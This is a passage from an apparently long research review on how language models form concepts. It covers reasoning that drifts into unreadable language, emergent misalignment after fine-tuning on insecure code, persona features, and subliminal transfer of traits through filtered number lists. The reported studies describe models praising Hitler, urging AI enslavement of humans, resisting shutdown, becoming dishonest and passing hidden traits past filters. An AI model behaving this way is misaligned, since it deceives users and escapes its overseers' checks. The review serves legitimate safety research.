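In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model trained in nearly this way (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The developers started from a base model and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The penalty for straying from a reference model was weak, and the developers replaced that reference with the latest version every 400 steps, so small changes could add up. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from an American mathematics competition, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

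For the next model, R1, the developers first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They also added a reward for using one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

If the question called for English, reasoning in which 80 of 100 words are English would earn a reward of 0.8. When the developers tested this reward separately on a smaller model, the language stayed consistent and mathematics results were about the same, but programming results were slightly worse. They accepted this drop because people prefer reasoning they can read.

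Mixing languages does not require new concepts. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) doubt that it counts as a real departure from human language, and note that bilingual people do it too. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as reinforcement learning went on, models' reasoning reverted to whichever language dominated their original training text, and their performance in languages with little text collapsed.

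A switch of language could change which human categories a model uses. GPT-4 divided blue into *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue) when it answered in Russian but not in English. If a model switches from reasoning in Russian to English, that distinction may affect its reasoning less. The model would still be using a human grouping, though a different one, and it might still make the Russian distinction when asked.

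### Odd wording or changed concepts

A reasoning model can also stay in one language and use it strangely. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. "Owner-gated" is an unusual expression, but it can be translated in a few ordinary words, so people already have the category behind it.

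Sullivan and Koller see a deeper change in a small Llama model that they trained with rewards for correct answers. Asked for the price of a dog's grooming after a 30% discount on $100, the model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" and subtracted the discount from that. They argue that the model confused the cost of the dog with the cost of the grooming, so what its words referred to had changed. But the model's last line correctly gave $70 as the cost of the grooming, and "the cost of the dog" may have been loose shorthand for what the owner had to pay for the dog that day. To show a change of concept, the researchers would need to find the same confusion in other tasks, such as a question about buying a dog and then having it groomed.

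Their main experiment measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning. They trained three small base models on school mathematics problems in two ways. One group learned from written solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, rewarded only for right answers. Then they showed other models parts of the resulting reasoning, without the question, and had them guess which answer it was leading to. These readers were ordinary instruction-tuned models in some tests, and in others were models trained the same way as the one that wrote the reasoning, but with different random choices.

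| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after learning from solutions | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Correct answers after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Difference in legibility to ordinary models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Difference in legibility to models with the same training | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

A negative difference means that reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than learning from solutions. The difference was negative for Llama and Gemma, and comparing versions with similar accuracy gave much the same result. Models trained with the same reinforcement learning also had trouble following each other's reasoning, which suggests that each had developed its own patterns of reasoning.

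Qwen was different, probably because it could already solve many of the problems. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had given an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a task is new to the model and it has to discover how to solve it. This fits Clay and colleagues' finding that a simple reward mostly strengthens existing behavior, though three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for a general rule.

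The experiment also doesn't show how far the models moved from the original base models, because it compared the two kinds of training only with each other. Learning from written solutions may have made the reasoning clearer than it was in the base models, and part of the gap would then reflect that improvement rather than drift.

Sullivan and Koller support their conclusion with mathematical proofs. They define a model's drift as

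D = average over questions of Σ P(z, y) · log [ P(z, y) / π(z, y) ]

where P is the probability that a person would write the reasoning z and the answer y, and π is the model's probability. Drift is large when a model almost never writes things that people do write. They prove that learning from a fixed set of examples keeps drift below some limit, while a reward for correct answers sets no limit, because any reasoning that ends in the right answer earns the same. As they point out, this shows what such a reward allows, not what will happen.

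They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, and suggest that keeping reasoning readable may require giving up some performance. But their definition of drift includes being right more often than people. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and otherwise all make the same mistake, a model that is right more often has drifted by this definition, even if it words its reasoning exactly as they do in each case.

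| Model's chance of answering correctly | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
| 100% | Infinite |

The drift becomes infinite even though the model never uses an unusual word. Sullivan and Koller accept that the increase can come from the answers alone, but reply that on a problem most people get wrong, a model that kept people's faulty reasoning and still gave the right answer would have to be using the same words with a different meaning. But the model could also write correct reasoning in plain English, which few people would have managed. The proof therefore doesn't show that better reasoning has to become stranger. DeepSeek's small loss in programming is more direct evidence of how much readability reduces performance.

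Reasoning can also be hard to follow because it leaves out steps. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models parts of 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and had them try to finish the problems. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came second to last in helping weaker models. Kimi K2 Thinking was one exception, ranking first in helpfulness and among the most accurate. The measure mainly reflects how fully a model spells out its steps. A beginner can likewise struggle to follow an expert who skips the easy parts of a proof, even when the expert uses every word in its usual sense.

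The most suggestive evidence of private meaning comes from larger models. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2025 study by Jose in which leading reasoning models sometimes wrote passages that people could not understand, and removing those passages made the models' results considerably worse. The passages evidently helped, though perhaps only by giving the models more computation before answering. Sullivan and Koller tested for this in their own small models by substituting reasoning of similar length from a different problem. The models became much less likely to give their original answers, so they were using the content of the reasoning. But a private word can still stand for an ordinary category, and Gemini's "Tovo" in Imel and Zaslavsky's chains may have been just another name for red if Gemini recognized the colors.

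## How models extend a lesson from a few examples

Suppose someone shows a model ten film reviews, five labeled A and five labeled B. The A reviews are all favorable and end with an exclamation mark, and the B reviews are all unfavorable and end with a period. The model then has to label a favorable review that ends with a period. Sorting by opinion and sorting by punctuation both fit the examples, so the label it gives shows which rule it learned. This is a practical case of Goodman's problem, and a model that rates similarity as people do could still learn a rule that people wouldn't.

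### Opinion or punctuation

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) ran tests of this kind on GPT-3 models. The models had a strong bias toward sorting texts by the opinion expressed rather than by surface features such as punctuation. Instructions or more meaningful labels often changed which feature a model used, but the strongest biases were hard to overcome.

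Most people would probably go by opinion too. Copying human text could explain the match, since the web has many reviews sorted by whether the writer liked something and hardly any sorted by punctuation. Ending with an exclamation mark is also a much less contrived property than grue.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a language model learns green rather than something like grue. A researcher could teach a model the made-up word "dorf" with four examples: lime, grass, frog and emerald. All are green, but they also fit the rule "green if the name has fewer than eight letters, otherwise blue". The model would then choose whether "dorf" applies to a cucumber, which is green, or a blueberry, which fits only the second rule. Current chatbots would almost certainly choose the cucumber, because they have read so much about colors. A harder version would use things that people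 have no words for, such as the circles with spokes that Imel and Zaslavsky showed to Gemini.

### Names for new objects

Children solve a version of this problem whenever they learn a word. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists several assumptions that help them. They assume that a new word names a whole object rather than a part of it, and that an object has only one name (mutual exclusivity). They also extend a name to things with the same shape rather than the same color or texture, which psychologists call the shape bias.

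Whether a network has a shape bias depends partly on the words it learns. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), a simulated agent that learned a balanced mix of words came to favor color. According to the study, shape words are more common than color words in the language of American children, which could push a learner toward shape instead. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that take both pictures and text, using images in which shape and texture suggest different objects. The models went by shape 62% to 64% of the time on average, compared with 96% for people.

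*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people extend new names. The researchers made pictures of 90 things: 30 familiar ones, 30 hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and 30 that resemble nothing real. They gave each a made-up name, such as "blomwich" for a chair, then altered every picture in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts or changing the texture. Thirty people and five models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw an original beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether the two could have the same name.

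Adding parts, removing parts and deforming the shape most lowered both people's and models' ratings of whether an object's name still applied, while changing its color made little difference. Correlations between the models' ratings and people's ranged from about 0.7 for the weakest model to 0.9 for GPT-4o mini. But the models extended the names much further. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, meaning they disagreed that the name still applied, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. People also became stricter about invented objects than about familiar ones, rating them about two points lower at the last step, but the models did not.

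Some of this extension may just reflect a tendency to agree. When shown pairs of completely different objects, one of the models, Qwen2-VL, gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases. The same study found that models used the made-up name least often for familiar objects, which resembles mutual exclusivity. Explaining that result doesn't require a special assumption about names, because "chair" is already a very likely word for a picture of a chair.

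### Insecure code

Models can extend a lesson much further after fine-tuning, which is training a finished model on a small, specialized set of examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by code with a security flaw and no warning. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to recommend crimes, praise the Nazis and write that AIs should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

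How often a model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code.

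The team also varied the training data to find out what the model was learning from. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* and Quanta Magazine report these results:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code, no warning | Yes |
| 500 examples of insecure code, no warning | Few |
| Secure code for the same requests | None |
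| The same insecure code, which the user requests for teaching | None |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Only when the trigger appears |
| Numbers such as 666, 911 and 1488 | Yes |

The teaching version is the most informative because it changed only the user's request and kept the model's side of every example the same, so the code itself can't have caused the harmful answers. The model apparently generalized from what the code implied about its writer. People distinguish a saboteur from someone who teaches a security class in the same way.

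Neo-Nazis use 1488 as a code, and 666 is the number of the devil in Christian tradition. Neither quantity is sinister in itself, so a model could connect these numbers with bad behavior only by learning what people associate with them. This suggests that the connection comes from human text.

To test whether the insecure-code model had simply lost its safety training, Betley's team also fine-tuned another model to accept harmful requests. This second model refused such requests less often than the insecure-code model did, but it was much less likely to give malicious answers to innocent questions.

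Before publishing, the team gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the work, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The survey suggests that few experts expected the outcome, though many people later said it was obvious.

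### Villains in the training text

If the model extended the category of bad people, it should have some internal representation of that category. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one. They first showed that training on material other than code could also cause broad misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects had this effect, while correct advice did not. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers also caused it, even though a reward is just a number and doesn't describe a bad character.

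The researchers then split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, using the same kind of technique that Chlapanis and colleagues applied to Gemma. Ten of the features that became more active after the harmful training strongly controlled the misalignment. Several of these respond to sarcasm, and the most powerful one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the reasoning of some of the o3-mini models.

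Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the source of the features, they found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. These matches support the view that the models copied the features from human text, but they don't prove it. Deleting the matching texts and retraining the models, the method Van Paridon and Lupyan used, would be a stronger test.

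Nadaf compared two explanations of why the lesson spreads. In the first, the model treats bad answers as evidence about who is writing and adjusts its representation of that writer, which affects its answers on every subject. In the second, the changes that help with the narrow task also happen to alter other behavior. Only the first requires the model to have a general representation of the writer before fine-tuning starts.

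Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B process identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects, overlapping about 650 times as much as random directions would. Removing this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

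So this model already distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones in general, and that distinction can control how it answers. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so there was nothing to generalize. In this smaller model, adding a teaching request to the insecure code also didn't reduce misaligned answers. The rate was 1.8% to 5.2% without the request and 4.5% to 8.0% with it. Some models may therefore lack the human-like sensitivity to the writer's intention.

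The way a model generalizes may also change during its original training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that saved versions of the same model from that training generalize differently after fine-tuning on insecure code. The study suggests that the representations behind the effect can suddenly break and recover.

### Old bird names

Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported odder cases that had nothing to do with good and bad. In the best known, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) counts six such datasets in that work and notes that the effects do not always return when researchers repeat the training. Newer commercial models have had similar problems, and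 Ye and colleagues mention that data meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

The bird names are consistent with two lessons: use old names for birds, or answer as someone from the nineteenth century. One suggestion is that GPT-4.1 had read many texts by nineteenth-century writers, but none by anyone who wrote that way only about birds. In a comment on LessWrong, Saarikivi considers this almost certainly true.

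A speaker who talks about birds as if living in the nineteenth century, and about everything else as if living today, is a little like grue, because an arbitrary switch joins two ordinary characters. By Lewis's reasoning, the broad lesson may be the more natural one, even though it surprises us. We expect the narrow lesson because we know that trainers usually want to change one habit and leave the rest alone, which the examples don't show.

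If that is right, examples of normal behavior on other subjects should keep the lesson narrow. Saarikivi proposes testing this by mixing modern answers into the bird data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a similar mixture for bad advice. Half of the examples came from datasets that had caused broad misalignment in earlier work, and the other half were ordinary chats. Five of the six models showed almost no misalignment on other subjects, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. These results agree with what Evans suggests in a talk about *Emergent Misalignment*, that the training rewards malice in one area and puts no pressure on the model to behave well elsewhere.

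Adding good examples does not always stop a model's bad behavior from spreading to other subjects. Wang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of correct and incorrect health advice, and found some misalignment when only a quarter of the answers were wrong. However, the correct answers were also about health, so those answers could not teach the model to limit its bad behavior to that subject.

How far a lesson spreads also depends on the context of the training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained two models on four behaviors under various system prompts, standing instructions that can assign a model a character. The further the assigned character was from the model's usual one, the less the behavior spread to other contexts. A strange character gives the model an obvious limit on where the lesson applies, as the security class does for insecure code.

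### Human categories and foreign leaps

On one reading of these results, models extend categories that people recognize, such as bad character or old-fashionedness. That would be inheritance in the most demanding sense, because the category would determine how the model behaves in new cases. On the other reading, people do not generalize this broadly. A programmer who learns to write insecure code does not start to admire Hitler, and a birdwatcher who learns old names does not start to believe they live in the past.

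Both readings could be partly right, because a model can use a human category and apply it more widely than people would. Someone who read 6,000 pieces of secretly sabotaged code might well conclude that the writer was malicious and expect malice from that writer on other subjects, but would not become malicious. Fine-tuning doesn't separate expecting malice from acting maliciously, because a model that learns to predict a writer's text also learns to produce it.

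The survey of safety researchers covered how surprising the model's behavior would be, so it can't show which reading is right. A better test would be to show people the training examples and ask them how the same writer would answer other questions. If their guesses matched the fine-tuned model's answers, the model would probably be extending a human category. If they saw no connection between the examples and the model's answers, the category would more likely be specific to the model.

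A second test is whether the new answers fit together. According to the persona selection model, later training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned from text. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) observes that this theory does not predict how coherent the new character will be. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4o answered most questions normally even after training on insecure code. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments do not all seem to have adopted the same villainous character, since those trained on insecure code wrote more about control and invading privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

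Models' descriptions of themselves could also help show what they learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) distinguishes narrow descriptions, such as "I can say that moon is made of cheese", from broad ones, such as "I give false information". A broad description would suggest that the model had learned the general category, though what a model reports may not match how it behaves.

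Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested whether a language model would connect sports team preferences with political beliefs, as many Americans would. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to prefer sports teams from the American South and another to prefer teams from coastal states, and predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies' political answers changed in similar ways, without a clear lean in either direction. For instance, both became more favorable to gun rights, and both sometimes strongly supported abortion.

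This counts against the idea that models reliably extend the categories people expect. But each copy had fewer than 100 training examples, and Betley's team had found little effect from 500 examples. The training may also have taught the models to express opinions of any kind, or just made them less coherent. When Terry asked for explanations, the models sometimes contradicted their ratings.

Ye and colleagues came closer to running the test that would distinguish between the readings. They used automated searches to create 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but have unexpected effects, such as making a model resist shutdown or act distressed. 21 machine-learning researchers and GPT-5.6 looked at examples from some of these datasets and guessed which of eight behaviors each dataset would cause.

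| | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose any behavior that the data caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Chose the behavior that the data was designed to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance, so many of these effects do not follow from categories people can easily recognize in the data. One dataset's questions were about everyday matters, yet a model trained on it apologized repeatedly when criticized. But Ye and colleagues had searched for surprising cases, so the datasets show that such effects occur, not how common they are.

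GPT-5.6's advantage is harder to interpret. Much of its score in the first row came from guessing that a model would resist shutdown, and 67% of the datasets did cause this behavior. The researchers also picked the datasets partly by how often versions of GPT-5.6 misjudged them, which affects its score on both measures. People saw only 10 of about 150 examples unless they asked for more, which they did in 35% of cases.

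A lesson can spread in a mathematically regular way that people would not have predicted. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate of a trained behavior on one subject often predicts its rate on another, after researchers fit a formula to that pair of subjects. The formula can forecast how far a behavior will spread without explaining why the model treats the two subjects as related.

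If the unexpected leaps reflect groupings that models share, the same data should affect different models in similar ways. Ye and colleagues designed their datasets using one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and 72% of the datasets also caused the intended behavior in all five of the other Qwen and Llama models tested. That share fell to 53% among the datasets that every version of GPT-5.6 misjudged, so some of the oddest leaps may be specific to a single model.

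## Associations that models share with each other and not with people

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Later experiments suggest that such links between numbers and owls mostly hold between copies of the same model, so they are weak evidence of an association that language models in general share and people lack. Research on teaching models new words offers a better candidate.

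### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud's team instructed GPT-4.1, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the "student", on those lists without giving it the instruction. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

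A filter removed anything related to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and kept only replies made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. Cloud's team also used language models to search the data for the hidden preference, but none of these attempts identified it, according to Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

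Harmful behavior can spread in the same way. A student model trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Numbers such as 666 and 1488 had a similar effect in the research on insecure code, but people know what those numbers stand for.

The effect depends heavily on how researchers train and question the student. Nief and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. One student, a Qwen model, was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, under an instruction that began "You are Qwen". It mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the same instruction and 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues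 (2026) also found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect is usually absent in full training, but that penalties restraining the training can bring it back.

### Why a shared starting point matters

In Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, compares the teacher model to a professor who drinks and gambles but talks only about basket weaving in class. Some of the students still become addicted to alcohol and gambling. The analogy leaves out the important condition that the student model usually has to start as a copy of the teacher model.

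A made-up model with only two adjustable numbers, p and q, shows why this matters. Both start at 0. The model's preference for owls is p + 2q, and its tendency to write 87 is p − 3q. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises p to 0.1 and q to 0.2, which brings the preference to 0.5. As a side effect, its tendency to write 87 falls to −0.5.

Two students now learn to imitate only the teacher's tendency to write 87. The first uses the same formulas as the teacher, but in the second, the tendency to write 87 is 2p + q. After one training step of the same size, they end up as follows.

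| Student | p | q | Tendency to write 87 | Liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same formulas as the teacher | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Different formula for 87 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.2 |

The first student comes to like owls, although its training never involved owls. The second learns part of what the first learned about 87 and comes to like owls less.

This is not a lucky choice of formulas. Let δ be the teacher's change in parameters, and let J be the table of how much each output shifts when each parameter changes. If the student starts from the same parameters and training reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, a small step changes its parameters by about ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

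(ηJᵀJδ) · δ = η‖Jδ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar theorem. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, describe it as showing that if the student and teacher began with the same parameters, one small enough step of training on any output from the teacher moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's on average.

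The theorem does not cover real training, which takes thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested training over many steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learned from real digits. The student started with the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

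The student's training steps overlapped only slightly with the direction that improves digit recognition, but the overlap was positive in 78% of steps. Removing this overlap reduced accuracy to 10% without making the student worse at matching the extra outputs. The teacher must also stay close to the shared starting point. When Chauhan and Shah trained the teacher in larger steps, it still classified 95% of digits correctly, but its student did no better than guessing.

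Training on noise changed this student in ways that work in one particular set of parameters. The student did not learn by finding a category in its data, because noise contains no digits to group. A preference for owls may pass between copies of GPT-4.1 in the same way.

### Different models, different numbers

Nature Asia reports that transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examines which shared properties matter, using small base models called Pythia, some of which differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training text. It compares each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the teacher's animal preference. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the teacher's animal was higher than every control's,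 and the typical gain in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different design | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to be the same model. But most of the effect disappears when they differ, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students had become worse at predicting text. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights, so it doesn't require low-rank training either.

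Preferences spread more easily between different models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to train small models. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But the student also learns the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even if the text never mentions animals. In a related method that used only the teacher's most likely words, excluding animal names eliminated almost all the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. Prose can contain hints of meaning that a filter misses, so ordinary human associations might explain those results.

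In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) tested, without a teacher model, whether the same numbers favor elephants in every model, as they should if numbers had a shared meaning for models. They trained models on random numbers and calculated how much each number pushed a model toward naming elephants as its favorite animal. They could change a model's favorite by leaving selected numbers out of the training. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those built by the same recipe with different random choices.

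*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar mismatch when a model with a hidden trait acted as a judge and scored a student's outputs. Which scores the trait raised or lowered depended on the model used as the judge. These changes correlated at no more than 0.12 with those of a judge built from the student's own model. The number 87, for example, might be associated with owls in one model but not in another.

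### Human categories in an accidental code

The associations between numbers and animals may be accidental even if the animals fall into familiar groups. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction. Training a student model on numbers generated under that instruction shifted its activity in a similar direction, and adding that direction to the original model made it favor cats without training. Blank and colleagues propose that such a direction makes cats a likelier answer, an effect other models could share, and also disturbs the choice of numbers in ways peculiar to one model.

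Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers reflect learned meanings. For example, a model that prefers cats might generate more nines because people say cats have nine lives. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights before making the teacher and student from it. Noise should weaken learned associations, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. They concluded that accidental connections play a key role in transfer, and that a teacher that prefers lions and one that prefers tigers need not generate similar numbers.

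*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) counts against that last conclusion. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers one of 30 favorite colors, animals or cities and measured how much the student's probability of giving each possible answer grew. When a student was trained on numbers from a teacher whose favorite color was emerald, its probability of answering "green" grew by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite. In 56%, an answer that people would group with the favorite gained more, such as a color of the same family or a city in the same region.

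Similar favorites also tended to change the teacher's numbers in similar ways. The similarity of these changes correlated with the transfer from one favorite to another, at 0.63 for colors and 0.36 for cities and animals.

Both results make sense if the numbers are an accidental code for categories that the model learned from people. Suppose emerald and green lie close together in a model's similarity space. Favoring either would then shift the model's internal activity in a similar direction and change its numbers in similar ways, even if those changes are arbitrary. A copy of the model would share this code, so it would learn something like "green". All of Zhao and Zhong's students started from the same model as their teachers, so the experiment does not show that different models share the code.

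### Words that act as synonyms for a model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found an unexpected association that carried over to another model. They added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's embedding. Each training example paired a request for the kind of answer named by the new word with an answer that had a particular quality, such as being one sentence long.

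After this training, the new word reliably produced one-sentence answers. The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". They tested this on a copy of Gemma that had never learned the new word by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. The average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a lack recipe for tiramisu, Gemma gave only a few ingredients and the word "Repeat".

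Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They tested synonyms for seven made-up words and measured how far each synonym moved Gemma from its usual answers toward the training examples, where 0% means no change and 100% means a full match. The table shows some of the results.

| What the made-up word produced | Gemma's synonym | Effect of the synonym |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | statement | 86% |
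| One-sentence answers | record | 0% |
| Short answers | identical | 57% |
| Refusals | nonfunctional | 44% |
| Flattery | unrivaled | 25% |
| Wrong answers | tiny | 24% |
| Long answers | detailed | −6% |

Some of these associations are unsurprising, since a person asked for a "statement answer" might also write one sentence. Others are odd. "Identical" made answers much shorter, while "detailed" did not make them longer.

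Gemma's suggestions alone are weak evidence of what a new word means to it. The researchers started each new embedding from that of an existing word, and some of the synonyms Gemma suggested were closer to that word than to what the training taught. For example, the made-up word that made Gemma use "like" more often started from "single". Gemma suggested "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" as synonyms, and these had almost no effect. The better evidence is that a word changes the answers of a model that never had the training. The comparison with "record" shows that not every strange request makes Gemma brief.

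The study tested only "lack" in a second model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4, so the association is not unique to Gemma. But Google developed both models, which may have learned from similar data, and nobody has reported the same test on models from other companies. The study also didn't test people, some of whom might guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out. If models from several companies gave shorter answers, while people ignored the word or were only puzzled by it, "lack" would be a clear case of an association that models share with each other and not with people.

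Even then, only the link between the word and its effect would be strange, because brevity is a human category. Another of the study's made-up words referred to answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People have no ordinary word for this category, and though they can easily understand the definition, it does not tell them which answers qualify. Gemma produced qualifying answers 67% of the time after learning the word, compared with 28% when it saw only a few examples in its prompt.

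People may be able to learn some of these categories and use them too. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. They describe research in which four top grandmasters learned chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human.

### Features without human names

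Researchers can also look for unfamiliar categories inside a model without relying on the model's own description. A tool called a crosscoder finds a single list of features that accounts for the internal activity of two or more models as they process the same text. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores each feature by how much of its use comes from each model. With two models, a score of 0.5 means both use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means almost all of its use comes from one of them.

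*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used a crosscoder to compare a dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. The crosscoder accounted for about 87% of the variation in the models' activity and found features specific to each model, with fewer in the mixture-of-experts model. The study did not establish what these features respond to. Some may be familiar categories that only one model keeps separate, as GPT-3.5 did with frozen treats and hot drinks. Others may be artifacts of the method. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, an older way of training crosscoders can make shared features look specific to one model.

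A feature that nobody can describe might respond to a category that people lack, but it might also be a mixture of several ordinary features, or noise like the dimensions that Du and colleagues derived from random numbers.

Methods for describing what a model has learned can also fail when the answer is known. Hadley and Gultepe trained Llama models on numbers from teacher models instructed to love eagles or owls, and the students then named their teacher's animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe examined what had changed inside the students with a standard method that lists the words a change directly promotes. The lists began with "Question" and continued with punctuation and fragments of words. Someone who saw only those lists might have concluded that the students had learned something with no human name, when they had learned to prefer eagles or owls.

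## Whether the agreement comes from people or from the world

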